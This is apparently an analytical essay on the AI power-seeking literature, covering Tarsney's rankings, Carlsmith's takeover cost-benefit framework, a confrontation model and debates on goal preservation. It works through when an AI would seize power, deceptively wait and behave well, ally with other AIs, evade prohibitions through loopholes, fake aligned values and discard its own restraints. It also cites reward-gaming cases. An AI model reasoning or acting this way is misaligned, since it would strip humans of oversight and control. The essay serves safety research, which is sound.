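*p* < (*U*₁ − *U*₀) / (*U*₁ − *L*)

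If the new position widens the set of available lotteries in every direction, *U*₁ is greater than *U*₀ and the right-hand side is above zero, so every agent with a preference between outcomes would accept *some* risk to reach it. If the new position is better only by inclusion, a particular agent may have no use for the extra lotteries, in which case it would accept no risk.

How much risk an agent would accept to gain power depends on its goals and on how much power is available. For example (the numbers are the author's own), suppose an agent values three outcomes at 1, 1/2 and 0, and each has a one in three chance, so its expected value is 0.5. If it seeks power and fails, it is certain to get the worst outcome. If success would let it move one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other, its expected value after success would be 0.51, and it would accept a risk of failure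 of just under 2 per cent. If success would let it move 20 percentage points, that value would be 0.7, and it would accept a risk of nearly 29 per cent. Interiority applies to both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Tarsney thinks it would be most interesting to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure is costly, but this requires assumptions about the agent's goals that nobody has yet justified.

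### Why no ranking covers every choice

All four of Tarsney's rankings leave some pairs of positions uncompared. He proves that when there are three or more outcomes, no ranking that compares every pair can be even weakly convergent.

Suppose there are three possible outcomes, and an agent has to choose between two kinds of influence over them, *veto* and *boost*. With veto, it rules out one outcome and gets even odds on the other two. With boost, it raises the chance of one outcome to 3/5 and leaves a 1/5 chance of each of the others.

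| Agent | Expected utility of veto | Expected utility of boost |
|---|---|---|
| Content with two outcomes (values 1, 1, 0) | 1 | 4/5 |
| Content with one outcome (values 1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers veto, because it only needs to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please prefers boost. Tarsney's assumptions are consistent with nearly all random agents being easy to please, and also with nearly all being hard to please, so they don't determine which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

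A better measure of power wouldn't help predict what the agent will choose. Tarsney considers scoring a position by taking the highest probability the agent could give each event and averaging over all events. Over the three single outcomes and the three pairs, veto averages 0.75 and boost 0.70, by the author's calculation. Veto therefore gives the agent more power by this measure, but agents that are hard to please still choose boost.

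Knowing more about an agent's goals helps predict its choices. If an agent values its best outcome at 1, its worst at 0 and the third at *m*, it prefers veto whenever *m* is above 1/3. When the three values are independent draws from a uniform distribution, this happens two-thirds of the time. With the exponential distribution from the previous section, where a few outcomes are far better than the rest, it happens exactly half the time. (These figures are also the author's own.) To predict what an AI would choose, we would need to know something about how it acquired its goals. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he allows that training could predictably make them uninterested in power.

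### Absolute power

This limitation matters less if an agent could gain *absolute power*, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such an agent wouldn't have to choose between veto and boost, because it could bring about its favourite outcome. No other position could be worth more to it, whatever it wants. No agent is likely ever to have quite that much power, but an agent would value nearly absolute power almost as highly, because small differences in the available lotteries make only small differences in expected utility.

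Tarsney concludes that most agents that maximize expected utility would have reason to seek absolute or nearly absolute power, unless their prospects without it were already very good or they stood to lose a great deal by seeking it. Like the AI with one open-ended preference, an agent that would be left with nothing if it failed would try only if its chance of success were greater than the value of its present position, on a scale where having nothing is 0 and its favourite outcome is 1.

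He contrasts this with a world of many powers, much like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals can't hope to come close to absolute power. Seeking power in such a world usually carries great risks and rules out some desirable things, such as a quiet private life. AI agents in that position would mostly face choices that can't be settled by ranking the options by power, so instrumental convergence might be of relatively little use in predicting what they would do.

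## When does taking over beat the best alternative?

Whether a particular AI system has enough reason to seek something like Tarsney's absolute power depends on its options and how much it likes each one. Carlsmith set out a way to compare those options in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), and revised it in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (February 2025). He thinks that people who appeal to instrumental convergence, including himself in earlier work, have often been too vague about how an AI gets from having some reason to seek power to having enough reason.

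### Before the choice arises

An AI can't rationally choose to seize power unless it can make plans and those plans drive what it does. A language model might write a decent business plan without choosing its words based on their predicted effects. The AI also has to stick to a plan long enough to carry it out, unlike someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't.

The AI also has to consider seizing power as an option, and it might fail to do so for two very different reasons. Most employees have never considered embezzling from their company, and would reject the idea at once if they did. A sociopath might never have thought of robbing his elderly neighbour, but would gladly do it if the idea occurred to him. Carlsmith thinks it would be worrying to rely on a superintelligent AI to keep overlooking a plan it would like. One reader of the 2024 post suggested that developers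 could give an AI low reward in training whenever it considers such plans, so that even a very capable planner might never look for them. This would help only if the training stopped the AI from considering the plans, and not just from showing signs that it was.

The AI must also care, at least a little, about how its actions affect the world over a period long enough for it to gain power and then use it. An AI that has to finish a coding task within ten minutes might benefit from more computers but have no time to hack into any.

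Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that meet these conditions, or come close, because they want AI that can run a company or design and carry out an experiment. He is less sure about the time horizon. An AI growing a company over five years has to care about results years away, but many useful tasks are short, and he sees no strong commercial case for an AI that cares about the unlimited future. Training might still produce one by accident, for instance if an AI took "be harmless" to include minimizing harm in the distant future. He also thinks people could get a lot of useful work out of systems that don't meet all the conditions, such as ones with short time horizons that search code for security holes.

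### The comparison

An AI that meets the conditions has to choose between its favourite plan for taking power and its best alternative, the option it likes most among those that don't involve seizing power. Carlsmith says the choice depends on five things:

- *S*, satisfaction: how much the AI values its best alternative.
- *A*, ambition: how much it values the power it would have after succeeding.
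- *I*, inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way.
- *F*, failure aversion: how much it dislikes trying and failing.
- *p*: how likely it thinks it is to succeed.

His example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She puts her chances at 50–50. Her satisfaction is how happy she is with her job and salary. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million that she would have to spend abroad, under a new name and hiding from the police. Her inhibition is how much she doesn't want to lie and steal. Her aversion to failure covers every kind of failure, from an unsuccessful hack that nobody notices to an arrest.

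Carlsmith gives no formula, and he doesn't assume that an AI calculates expected utilities exactly. In the author's own rendering, the AI chooses takeover when

*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

or, solving for *p*, when

*p* > (*S* + *F*) / (*A* − *I* + *F*)

The top of the fraction is what the AI loses if it tries and fails instead of taking its best alternative. The bottom is the difference in value between success and failure. If the employee values her present life at 60 and failure at −50, a theft with even odds of success appeals to her only if *A* − *I* is above 170, nearly three times the value of her present life.

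The next table shows what happens when one number changes at a time. The numbers are invented, so only the pattern matters.

| Case | *S* | *A* | *I* | *F* | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 79% |
| Better alternative | 85 | 100 | 10 | 50 | 96% |
| More ambition | 60 | 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 11% |
| Worse failure | 60 | 100 | 10 | 500 | 95% |
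| More inhibition | 60 | 100 | 30 | 50 | 92% |
| Still more inhibition | 60 | 100 | 45 | 50 | No chance is high enough |

In the last case, the AI prefers its best alternative (60) to a successful takeover (100 − 45 = 55), so it wouldn't try even if it were sure to win. Dislike of failure can't achieve this, because a larger *F* only pushes the required chance of success closer to 100 per cent, and an AI that is confident enough will still go ahead. So an AI that holds back only because it might lose becomes dangerous as it grows stronger, unless its alternative improves as well.

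Carlsmith uses the framework mainly to find ways to make takeover unattractive to an AI. He distinguishes *option control*, which changes what an AI can do and the consequences of doing it, from *motivation control*, which changes what it wants. Societies use both against crime, by making theft difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong. With the starting numbers, an AI with an 85 per cent chance of success would attempt a takeover. Better security that cut its chance to 70 per cent would deter it, and so would a better alternative worth 85. Making failure more painful would also raise the chance of success the AI would need before trying, but Carlsmith is very wary of punishing AI systems, for both ethical and practical reasons.

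The formula simplifies his picture in places. An AI may be reluctant to make an attempt because it is hard work, which is hardly an inhibition in the ordinary sense. An AI that lies and then fails has still lied, so *F* has to include its dislike of having lied. Some of the numbers could also be negative, for example if an AI disliked having power over people however it got that power.

### When takeover is almost certain to succeed

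Carlsmith uses the same factors to reconstruct what he sees as the classic argument for AI risk, which he finds in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and much of Yudkowsky's writing. Bostrom describes an AI with a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world completely. Carlsmith makes the slightly stronger assumption that the AI can take over very easily and by many different routes.

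Ease and variety affect different parts of the formula. As takeover gets easier, *p* approaches 1, the term for failure vanishes, and the AI chooses takeover if *A* − *I* is greater than *S*. Having many routes makes it easier for the AI to find one that its inhibitions don't rule out. If it refuses to lie, for example, it can look for a plan that doesn't count as lying by its own definition. If it has no objection to a plan, *I* is zero, and when *p* is also close to 1, the condition becomes *A* > *S*. The AI then needs only a slight preference for having taken over. Instrumental convergence seems to provide that preference, because most goals are at least a little easier to pursue with control of the world. Carlsmith expects ease and variety to usually go together, but in principle an AI could have only one route to power, be sure it would succeed, and still refuse to take it.

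As with the AI that has one open-ended preference, how certain this AI has to be depends on how slight its preference is. By the formula, its chance of failure must be smaller than

(*A* − *I* − *S*) / (*A* − *I* + *F*)

Yudkowsky describes an extremely slight preference in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. A superintelligence that surrounded the sun with solar collectors could keep the Earth lit by leaving a gap, giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, and says Arnault would refuse. If the AI valued energy in proportion to its amount and could lose everything by taking the remaining sunlight, it would leave the gap unless that risk was below one in 2.2 billion. But an AI that already had the rest of the sun's output would hardly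 be risking everything, so Yudkowsky's point still holds in the situation he has in mind.

### A model with guaranteed success

Some of the formal work also assumes easy success. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) considers an AI that earns the same reward at every step until humans shut it down, with a fixed probability of shutdown per step. The AI can "confront" them at any point. Confrontation carries a one-time penalty *C* and always succeeds, and afterwards nobody can shut the AI down.

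Suppose the AI earns 1 per step, discounts each later step by a factor of 0.99 and faces a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per step. Cooperating is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50. Confronting is worth 99 − *C*, because the AI forgoes its reward during the step in which it takes over and then collects rewards indefinitely. It therefore confronts unless *C* is above about 49. With a discount factor of 0.9, by the author's calculation, cooperating is worth about 9.2 and confronting 9 − *C*, so the AI would cooperate even if *C* were zero. At this risk of shutdown, an AI with a discount factor below about 0.91 fails Carlsmith's condition about time horizons, because it doesn't care enough about the future for a takeover to be worthwhile.

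Saklakov concludes that a capable and far-sighted AI will confront humans by default unless strong alignment or institutions prevent it. But the result changes considerably if a takeover can fail. Suppose that failure means immediate shutdown and that *C* is zero (this extension is also the author's own). The patient AI then prefers confrontation only if its chance of success is above 51 per cent. If humans reduce a cooperating AI's risk of shutdown to 0.1 per cent per step, cooperating is worth about 91. An AI that is sure to win still prefers confrontation, which is worth 99, but an AI that might lose now needs a 92 per cent chance of success.

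In another respect, the model may make takeover look less attractive than it is. The AI earns no more per step after taking over than before, so it gains only safety from shutdown. An AI that could use the world's resources would have more to gain, so it might accept worse odds of success.

### Who expects an easy takeover

Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to be able to win easily, and Bostrom takes the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage very seriously. *AI could defeat all of us combined*, an essay on the blog Cold Takes, argues that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone if something directed them towards that goal. It explicitly leaves aside whether or why they would attack. In Carlsmith's terms, the essay is about *p*, and a high *p* makes attempting takeover the better option only for an AI that prefers successful takeover to its best alternative.

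Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage if AI capabilities rose extremely fast. His best guess is that such a system, if released into today's world, would easily break through our best attempts to contain it. But he expects slightly weaker AI systems to exist before it arrives, and developers may have used them to improve computer security and to monitor the stronger system. Rival companies may also have systems that are nearly as strong. So he thinks people may well be able to avoid giving any single AI a decisive advantage, and that they should try.

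He thinks the argument has gaps even if takeover is easy. An AI might want to rule a flourishing kingdom, but if it could conquer the kingdom only with nuclear weapons, it would end up ruling a wasteland. So *A* has to be the value of the takeover that is actually available. Defenders can again suppose a more powerful AI that could take the kingdom intact.

Carlsmith also doubts that we can rely on a claim about what *most* possible sets of motives would favour. He credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with the observation that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but this is no reason to expect a car from a factory to break down. The manufacturer chooses the arrangement, and Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether AI developers can choose motives with anything like that much control.

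A reader commenting on the 2024 post complained that Gallow, Thorstad and others had been asking for this kind of cost-benefit analysis for some time, and that Carlsmith's 2021 report had left it out. Carlsmith quoted passages showing that he had discussed costs and benefits, and the reader withdrew the charge. But Carlsmith agreed that the discussion of instrumental convergence was among the report's weakest parts. He wrote that he doesn't think there is a very clean argument for expecting harmful power-seeking from AI systems that can't take over easily. He sees mostly a list of difficulties, which become more worrying as takeover gets easier. This is a substantial concession, because Carlsmith wrote a leading version of the argument, but it doesn't reduce the concern about systems that could take over almost at will.

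### How good is the alternative?

Another reader of the 2024 post accepted the framework but expected *S* to be "very close to zero". They thought that an AI's values would hardly overlap with ours, and that people couldn't credibly commit to giving a cooperative AI a share of the future. If developers tried to make a harmless plan the AI's best option, the reader expected it to choose plans that looked harmless while shifting the balance of power in its favour.

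Setting *S* to zero in the first row of the table lowers the required chance from 79 to 36 per cent. The threshold stays above zero because failure is still worse than the alternative. If the alternative is no better than failure, the threshold falls to zero and any chance of success is good enough. An AI might be in that position if it expected developers to replace it next week whatever it did. The restraint on an AI therefore comes from the gap between a peaceful outcome and a failed attempt, and people can widen that gap by treating cooperative systems well.

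Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons to expect the best alternative to be worse than a successful takeover. They think a superintelligence might care about a million strange things, and that happy, living and free humans wouldn't be the best way to satisfy any of them. They also think it would prefer not to share the universe with other superintelligences, because sharing leaves fewer resources for its open-ended preferences. If they are right, *A* is greater than *S*, which is enough to make takeover the better choice for an AI that is certain to win without violating any inhibition. But *S* need not be close to zero. Living alongside people could satisfy an AI's preferences poorly compared with owning everything, and still be much better than losing a war.

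Other readers questioned whether *A* would exceed *S* at all. One pointed out that takeover can be possible and easy without being rational. A more capable AI could take over more easily, but it may also gain more from compromise and lawful trade, so the advantage of takeover could shrink. An AI that wanted paperclips would not take over if doing so would leave it with even one fewer paperclip. A second reader thought this amounted to denying that takeover is easy, since the argument relied partly on losses from fighting and the risk of defeat. But the claim that the alternative may be better is a separate objection, and it would still apply to an AI that was certain to win.

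The value of the alternative also depends on how people respond to the threat of takeover. Saklakov argues that if an AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, and both sides know this, there is no stable peace, because rational humans would shut it down before it could act. The prospect of being shut down would make cooperation worth even less to the AI. In the version of the model where takeover can fail, an AI facing a 0.1 per cent risk of shutdown per step needs a 92 per cent chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile, but if the risk rises to 1 per cent, it needs only 51 per cent. Occasional shutdowns could therefore give a misaligned AI a motive to rebel that it would otherwise lack, unless they also made rebellion much less likely to succeed.

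### When the attempt might fail

Carl Shulman made this comparison long before Carlsmith. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), he argues that whether an AI attacks depends mainly on how the expected utility of cooperating compares with the utilities of successful and failed aggression. He thinks Omohundro's drives are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but can't count on it, because such an AI is less likely to win and also has less reason to fight.

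These two effects multiply. Suppose the minimum chance of success at which an AI system would attempt a takeover varies between systems, spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. If every system has a 30 per cent chance of success, 30 in 100 try and about nine succeed. Tripling that chance to 90 per cent means that 90 try and about 81 succeed, which is nine times as many.

Shulman suggests that if people can't build reliably safe AI, they should build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy. He also suggests that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what a potentially threatening AI would get by cooperating and what it would get by winning. Along similar lines, Mallen later proposed payments, and Thornley and MacAskill proposed wages for cautious AI.

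An AI with a small chance of taking over may have no interest in trying. Carlsmith objects to the common assumption that an AI will seize any opportunity to take over unless developers train it specifically not to. Ordinary training could leave an AI uninterested in a 1 per cent chance of ruling the world if trying required a lot of lying, stealing and murder. With *S*, *I* and *F* as in the first row of the table, *A* would have to be about 11,000 to justify a gamble at those odds, more than 180 times the value of the alternative. An AI that valued each additional galaxy as much as the last might well value success that highly.

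All of this concerns the AI's own estimate of its chances. Carlsmith assumes the estimate is reasonably accurate, but an AI that overrates itself could attempt a takeover that will almost certainly fail. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, points out that an AI that acted too early could still kill hundreds of millions of people without coming close to ruling the world.

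### Waiting, rivals and allies

Comparing one takeover plan with one alternative leaves out timing. Suppose the AI in the first row of the table has an 85 per cent chance of success today, which makes an attempt worth 69 to it, more than the 60 it gets by cooperating. If it expects a 99 per cent chance next year, an attempt then would be worth about 89, so its best option today is to wait, and it may behave perfectly in the meantime. The comparison therefore has to include what an AI expects to be able to do later, and good behaviour today is weak evidence that it prefers a peaceful future.

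Rivals can make waiting dangerous for an AI. Sotala imagines two AI systems that could each take over the world if they prepared for long enough. The longer either prepares, the more likely the other is to move first, so each has reason to act when its overall chance is highest, even if that chance is slim. If the AI in the table expects a rival to win and leave it with an outcome worth −40, only slightly better than a failed attempt, the chance of success it needs to justify an attempt falls from 79 to 7 per cent. Sotala describes a scenario in which many weak systems rebel for this reason, knowing that they will probably fail, and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. An AI might also break away from its developers to protect itself against stronger AI systems, without trying to take over the world.

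Several AI systems might instead work together to take over. Carlsmith notes that they would have to trust each other, divide the gains, and have a reason to ally against humanity rather than form an alliance that included people and left them a real share of power. As an analogy, he asks why a large group of people doesn't band together to steal everything a man called Bob owns. Morality and the law are part of the reason, but the theft would also be hard to organize, each thief would get only a small share, and there is no particular reason to target Bob.

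Even so, an alliance can make takeover worthwhile for systems that would not try it alone. Suppose ten AI systems each value sole control of the world at 1,000 and control of a tenth of it at 100, with the other numbers as in the first row of the table. Alone, each needs an 11 per cent chance of success to make an attempt worthwhile and has only 5 per cent, so none tries. If they join forces and would split the world equally, the alliance needs a 79 per cent chance. If it has a 90 per cent chance, all ten have reason to join.

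AIs may not need to agree on anything beforehand. If one openly attempts a takeover, Carlsmith thinks others might join in because the disorder improves their chances or because they want a share of the gains. They might also fear that people will tighten control over every AI if the first attempt fails. One system's decision can therefore change *S* and *p* for all the others.

This complicates Carlsmith's hope of avoiding a single dominant AI, because that hope relies on other powerful AI systems to keep any one AI in check. If those systems also want power, people depend on the choices of many AIs instead of one. Carlsmith thinks humanity is probably heading for a situation in which it stays in control only if AI systems don't want to take power or aren't able to. Some of the protection could come from tools that don't plan or pursue goals of their own, and from people, who start with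 most of the world's power and infrastructure.

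## Can other values and prohibitions outweigh the pull of power?

Carlsmith's comparison uses a single number for an AI's reluctance to do what a takeover requires. This suggests that a big enough prize could outweigh any scruple, but people's scruples aren't all like that. Someone might turn down a better-paid job because it is far from her friends, then accept when the employer doubles the salary. But no salary would persuade her to poison a rival candidate. And if she turned down a promotion because she hates being in charge of people, one that put her in charge of more people would appeal to her even less.

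An AI's other values could restrain it in three ways. A *weight* is a fixed amount that the agent subtracts from the value of the prize. A *prohibition* rules out certain acts whatever they would achieve. An *aversion* is a dislike of holding power, however the agent came by it. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith compares inhibitions to "deontological constraints", moral rules that forbid an act even when it would have good results. But he allows that a sufficiently ambitious AI might decide that lying or killing was worth it, in which case its inhibition would be only a weight.

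*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that anyone who argues from instrumental convergence has to specify how an agent balances conflicting goals. It could use weights, prohibitions or aversions, which lead to different choices as the potential gain grows.

The table shows how agents with each kind of restraint would respond to an all-or-nothing offer of power. The value of the power, *x*, is what it would do for the agent's other goals. The weight is 50, the aversion costs the agent *x*²/100, and the prohibition forbids something the agent would have to do to get the power. (The figures are the author's own.)

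| Value of the power | Weight | Prohibition | Aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts |
| 60 | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| 200 | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| 1,000 | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |

A weight restrains an agent only when little is at stake, while this aversion restrains it only when the prize is large. If the averse agent could choose how much power to take, it would stop at 50, but only because its dislike grows faster than the benefits. If the dislike were always half the value of the power, the agent would take everything on offer.

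A weight can also act like a prohibition until the agent values success more. In the previous section, an AI with an inhibition of 45 wouldn't attempt a takeover even if it was sure to win. If its ambition rises from 100 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, an 11 per cent chance of success is enough for it to try. A weight works as a permanent prohibition only if there is a limit to how much the agent can value success and the weight is large enough to deter it even at that limit.

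Prohibitions have a different weakness, which is that they are hard to apply to risk. Almost any large project has some small chance of killing someone, so an agent that refused to take any such chance could hardly do anything. Suppose it accepts any step with less than a one in 1,000 chance of causing a death. A plan with 1,000 steps, each carrying an independent one in 2,000 chance, meets this limit at every step but still has a 39 per cent chance of killing someone. The agent could avoid this by setting a limit for the whole plan. But if it then accepts more risk when the benefits are greater, its prohibition is again a weight to be balanced against those benefits.

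### How misaligned would an agent have to be?

Thorstad calls an AI misaligned if its goals are undesirable from a human perspective. He wouldn't be surprised if AI systems were misaligned to some degree. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody would expect it to overthrow humanity for that reason. An argument that misalignment would lead AI to disempower humanity therefore needs a much stronger kind of misalignment, and Thorstad describes two candidates.

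In *catastrophic underweighting*, the AI minds some kinds of human disempowerment far less than it should. In *rapid swamping*, it values some other goal so highly that the amount it could feasibly achieve would outweigh the loss. To see how these differ, let *D* be how bad the AI thinks it would be for humanity to lose power, let *v* be the value it places on each unit of its goal, and let *n* be the number of extra units that disempowering humanity would bring. Setting risk and prohibitions aside, the AI prefers to disempower humanity if

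*v* × *n* > *D*

Underweighting makes *D* too small. Swamping makes *v* × *n* too large, so an AI could mind disempowering us as much as we would want and still choose to do it.

The green tea example is less harmless than it looks. Suppose the AI values each extra cup at only a ten-billionth of *D*. By this report's own calculation, if it took control and made 8 billion people drink five extra cups a day, the roughly 14.6 trillion extra cups a year would be worth about 1,460 times *D*. Thorstad presumably has in mind an AI that stops valuing extra tea long before that, and if the total value of tea could never exceed *D*, no amount of it would be enough. So a small error in what an AI values can lead to swamping when a much larger one would not, if the value keeps adding up only in the case of the small error.

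Thorstad accepts that training can produce errors and that developers may fail to notice them. Sometimes the reward is a poor stand-in for what the developers want. One simulated agent was rewarded for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another system was meant to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block, so it turned the red block on its end. In other cases, as in CoinRun, the agent learns the wrong goal. An agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to pursue keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained in a world full of trees, learned to chop them down as fast as possible, and in new environments it destroyed the forest.

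He doubts that errors like these will scale up to underweighting or swamping. As systems become more capable and train in a wider range of situations, he expects their goals to go wrong less often and less badly, as happens with people. He adds that no known example of a misgeneralized goal comes close to what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires, and that many involve very simple systems. That simplicity weakens the evidence on both sides. We can't learn how a sophisticated agent would value people from one that understands only keys and chests, but the simple agent also has no opportunity to do anything catastrophic, so we can't infer from the small scale of the damage that its error was small.

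### Understanding a value and being moved by it

Much of Thorstad's optimism comes from language models such as GPT-4o, which refused on moral grounds to give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer. Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, whose work Thorstad draws on, argue that this moral understanding makes such models much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. When Thorstad suggested that GPT-4o play a game by collecting keys and ignoring the chests, the model rejected the idea because the game gave points only for opening chests.

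*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticizes the picture of an intelligent agent as an optimizer with one overriding goal that determines everything else it wants. Evolution instead gave people an immense variety of internal mechanisms, distributed throughout the body, that stand in for fitness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that a truly intelligent AI would have to be similarly flexible, and observes that training texts express a great diversity of human goals and values. If AI systems acquire that diversity, most plans to seize power would conflict with something they cared about. However, the texts also express ambition, greed and contempt, and flexibility could just as easily help an agent take advantage of an opportunity.

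The main reply to Thorstad is that an agent can understand a value without caring about it. A con artist, for example, may understand trust better than his victims do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) relates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to David Hume's argument that reason is the slave of the passions.

GPT-4o's answer about the keys illustrates the gap between understanding and caring, since an agent that loved keys for their own sake could also explain that they earn no points. But Hume's point shows only that an agent can understand without caring, and Thorstad doesn't need the two always to occur together. Developers train language models on human writing and then reward them for acting as decent people would. This may make the models care as well as understand, but it may also teach them to pretend. A reader discussing *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* cited the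 AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that faking the right values might be easier for a model to learn than adopting them, so training would tend to produce models that fake them.

### The letter of a prohibition

Even an AI that sincerely accepts a prohibition may find a plan that follows the letter of the rule but breaks its spirit. AI researchers call this the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem, because an agent that can't use its favourite plan will look for the most similar one that is still allowed. According to Carlsmith, the classic arguments for AI risk usually involve an AI that gets round its inhibitions in this way, rather than one whose ambition outweighs them. He gives the example of an AI that is forbidden to kill but not to design another system that will do the killing.

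The problem gets worse as the number of available plans grows. Suppose that a prohibition has a 99 per cent chance of covering any given route to power, independently of the others (the numbers are again invented). The chance that it covers every route is about 95 per cent if there are five, but less than 1 per cent if there are 500, in which case an AI that searches thoroughly will almost certainly find a gap. Carlsmith thinks that if an AI could take over only by a few specific means, such as hacking data centres or lying to people, it might sometimes be enough for developers to penalize the most obvious kinds of bad behaviour during training, even if this shaped the AI's motives quite imprecisely.

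The assumption of independence may make the prohibition look weaker than it is. An AI that understands why people object to lying can recognize a kind of deception that nobody mentioned in training, so a single general concern would cover many routes at once. The understanding that Thorstad emphasizes would help most here, as long as the AI also cares about the reason behind the rule.

Prohibitions on violence and crime may also fail to prevent AI systems from gaining power in ways that involve neither. A reader of Carlsmith's post imagined AI systems persuading people to hand over control willingly, or lobbying successfully for laws that allowed them to do enormous damage. An aversion to holding power would restrain an AI in these cases because it applies however the AI would gain power. But an AI with this aversion might still be willing to give power to another system that shared its goals.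 To rule that out, the AI would also have to care who else held power, which might give it a reason to interfere in human politics.

Developers could respond by adding prohibitions and making them broader. Carlsmith points out that an AI with too many inhibitions can't do its job. Running a shop takes money, stock and passwords, which are all small forms of power. A cautious AI will also mistake some harmless steps for forbidden ones. If it does this with 1 per cent of harmless steps and stops each time, it will finish a 200-step task only about 13 per cent of the time. If it asked a person instead of stopping, someone would have to answer about two unnecessary questions per task. Companies that want AI to work without supervision will be tempted to narrow the prohibitions, which leaves more gaps.

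### Would an agent keep its restraints?

An AI that can alter its own software might remove its inhibitions against seizing power. Carlsmith distinguishes inhibitions that an agent endorses from those it would discard if it could. Someone who considers her fear of flying irrational would gladly take a pill to cure it, but someone who believes in honesty wouldn't take a pill that made lying easy. If training gives an AI only something like a phobia about seizing power, the AI may get rid of it as soon as it can.

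Omohundro's and Bostrom's claim that agents protect their goals is reassuring for restraints that the AI endorses. An AI that cares about not deceiving people can foresee that it would deceive them if it lost that value, so it has a reason to keep the value. But the same reasoning would lead an AI with a harmful goal to resist correction.

Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler dispute the claim in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (*Philosophical Studies*, July 2025). They distinguish *means-rationality* (taking suitable means to one's ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality, because it is supposed to apply to agents whatever their ends. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can abandon a goal without ever being means-irrational.

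In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to give up the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a friend's offer of cake. She never fails to do what a goal she has at the time requires, because there is no cake to eat on Monday and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday.

The obvious objection is that Ronya went wrong on Monday night. A critic illustrates this with another character, Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose her goal overnight unless she presses a button to preserve it. On the first day, she wants the wall to be blue and knows it won't be unless she presses the button. Pressing it is therefore a necessary means to her end, and she is means-irrational on that first day if she doesn't press it.

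Southan, Ward and Semler discuss this as the "delay objection". They agree that it is normally irrational to ensure that you will later lack the means to your end, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself. They argue that by the time Marian fails to paint the wall, painting it is no longer her goal, so she never fails at a goal she has. The critic answers that Marian is irrational because she neglects a necessary means, whether or not she later fails at a goal she still has.

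The disagreement is partly about what it is to have a goal. In the discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, one reader described two ways in which an agent could evaluate the future. Let *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on be the states of the world at later times, and let *V*₀ be the agent's present values. An agent might evaluate every future state by those present values:

*V*₀(*s*₁) + *V*₀(*s*₂) + *V*₀(*s*₃) + …

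If Marian evaluates the future like this, she will press the button. Alternatively, an agent might evaluate each state by the values it will have when that state arrives:

*V*₁(*s*₁) + *V*₂(*s*₂) + *V*₃(*s*₃) + …

This agent doesn't mind losing a goal as such, but the reader pointed out that it would want to give itself very easy goals. Southan replied that the argument doesn't assume any particular utility function or predict what an agent will do. He wrote that abandoning a goal need not satisfy anything and leaves nothing unsatisfied.

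His position has some support in the wider philosophy of rationality. Suppose someone has an end and believes that a certain means is necessary for it, but doesn't intend to take that means. On one well-known view, she can become coherent by intending the means, giving up the end or giving up the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* describes the objection that these responses don't seem equally rational. Giving up a belief just because it is inconvenient seems worse than either of the others. But even if giving up an end is a good way to become coherent, Marian's critic can say that she still had the end when she decided not to press the button.

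The critic seems right about any agent that cares, as most people do, about what happens after its goals have changed. But Southan accepts that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and denies only that instrumental rationality forbids giving the goal up. This is compatible with Gallow's result that an agent with random desires is more likely than not to keep them. Southan also grants that there could be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to preserve its goals, such as its resemblance to people or to present-day AI.

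If abandoning a goal can be rational, restraints and harmful goals are both less secure than Omohundro and Bostrom suggest. A restraint may be especially easy to lose when it makes no difference to what the AI does. Another reader imagined an AI that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone and plans only two steps ahead, first getting materials and then making paperclips. If killing people wouldn't produce more paperclips at the second step, the AI will act the same way whether or not it cares about human life, so it has no reason to keep caring. An AI that planned further ahead would have a reason, because killing might become useful later.

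A prohibition's effect also depends heavily on what it forbids. An AI that is only forbidden to deceive people now could change itself today so that it was willing to deceive them tomorrow. It would keep the prohibition only if it also cared about how it acted in the future.

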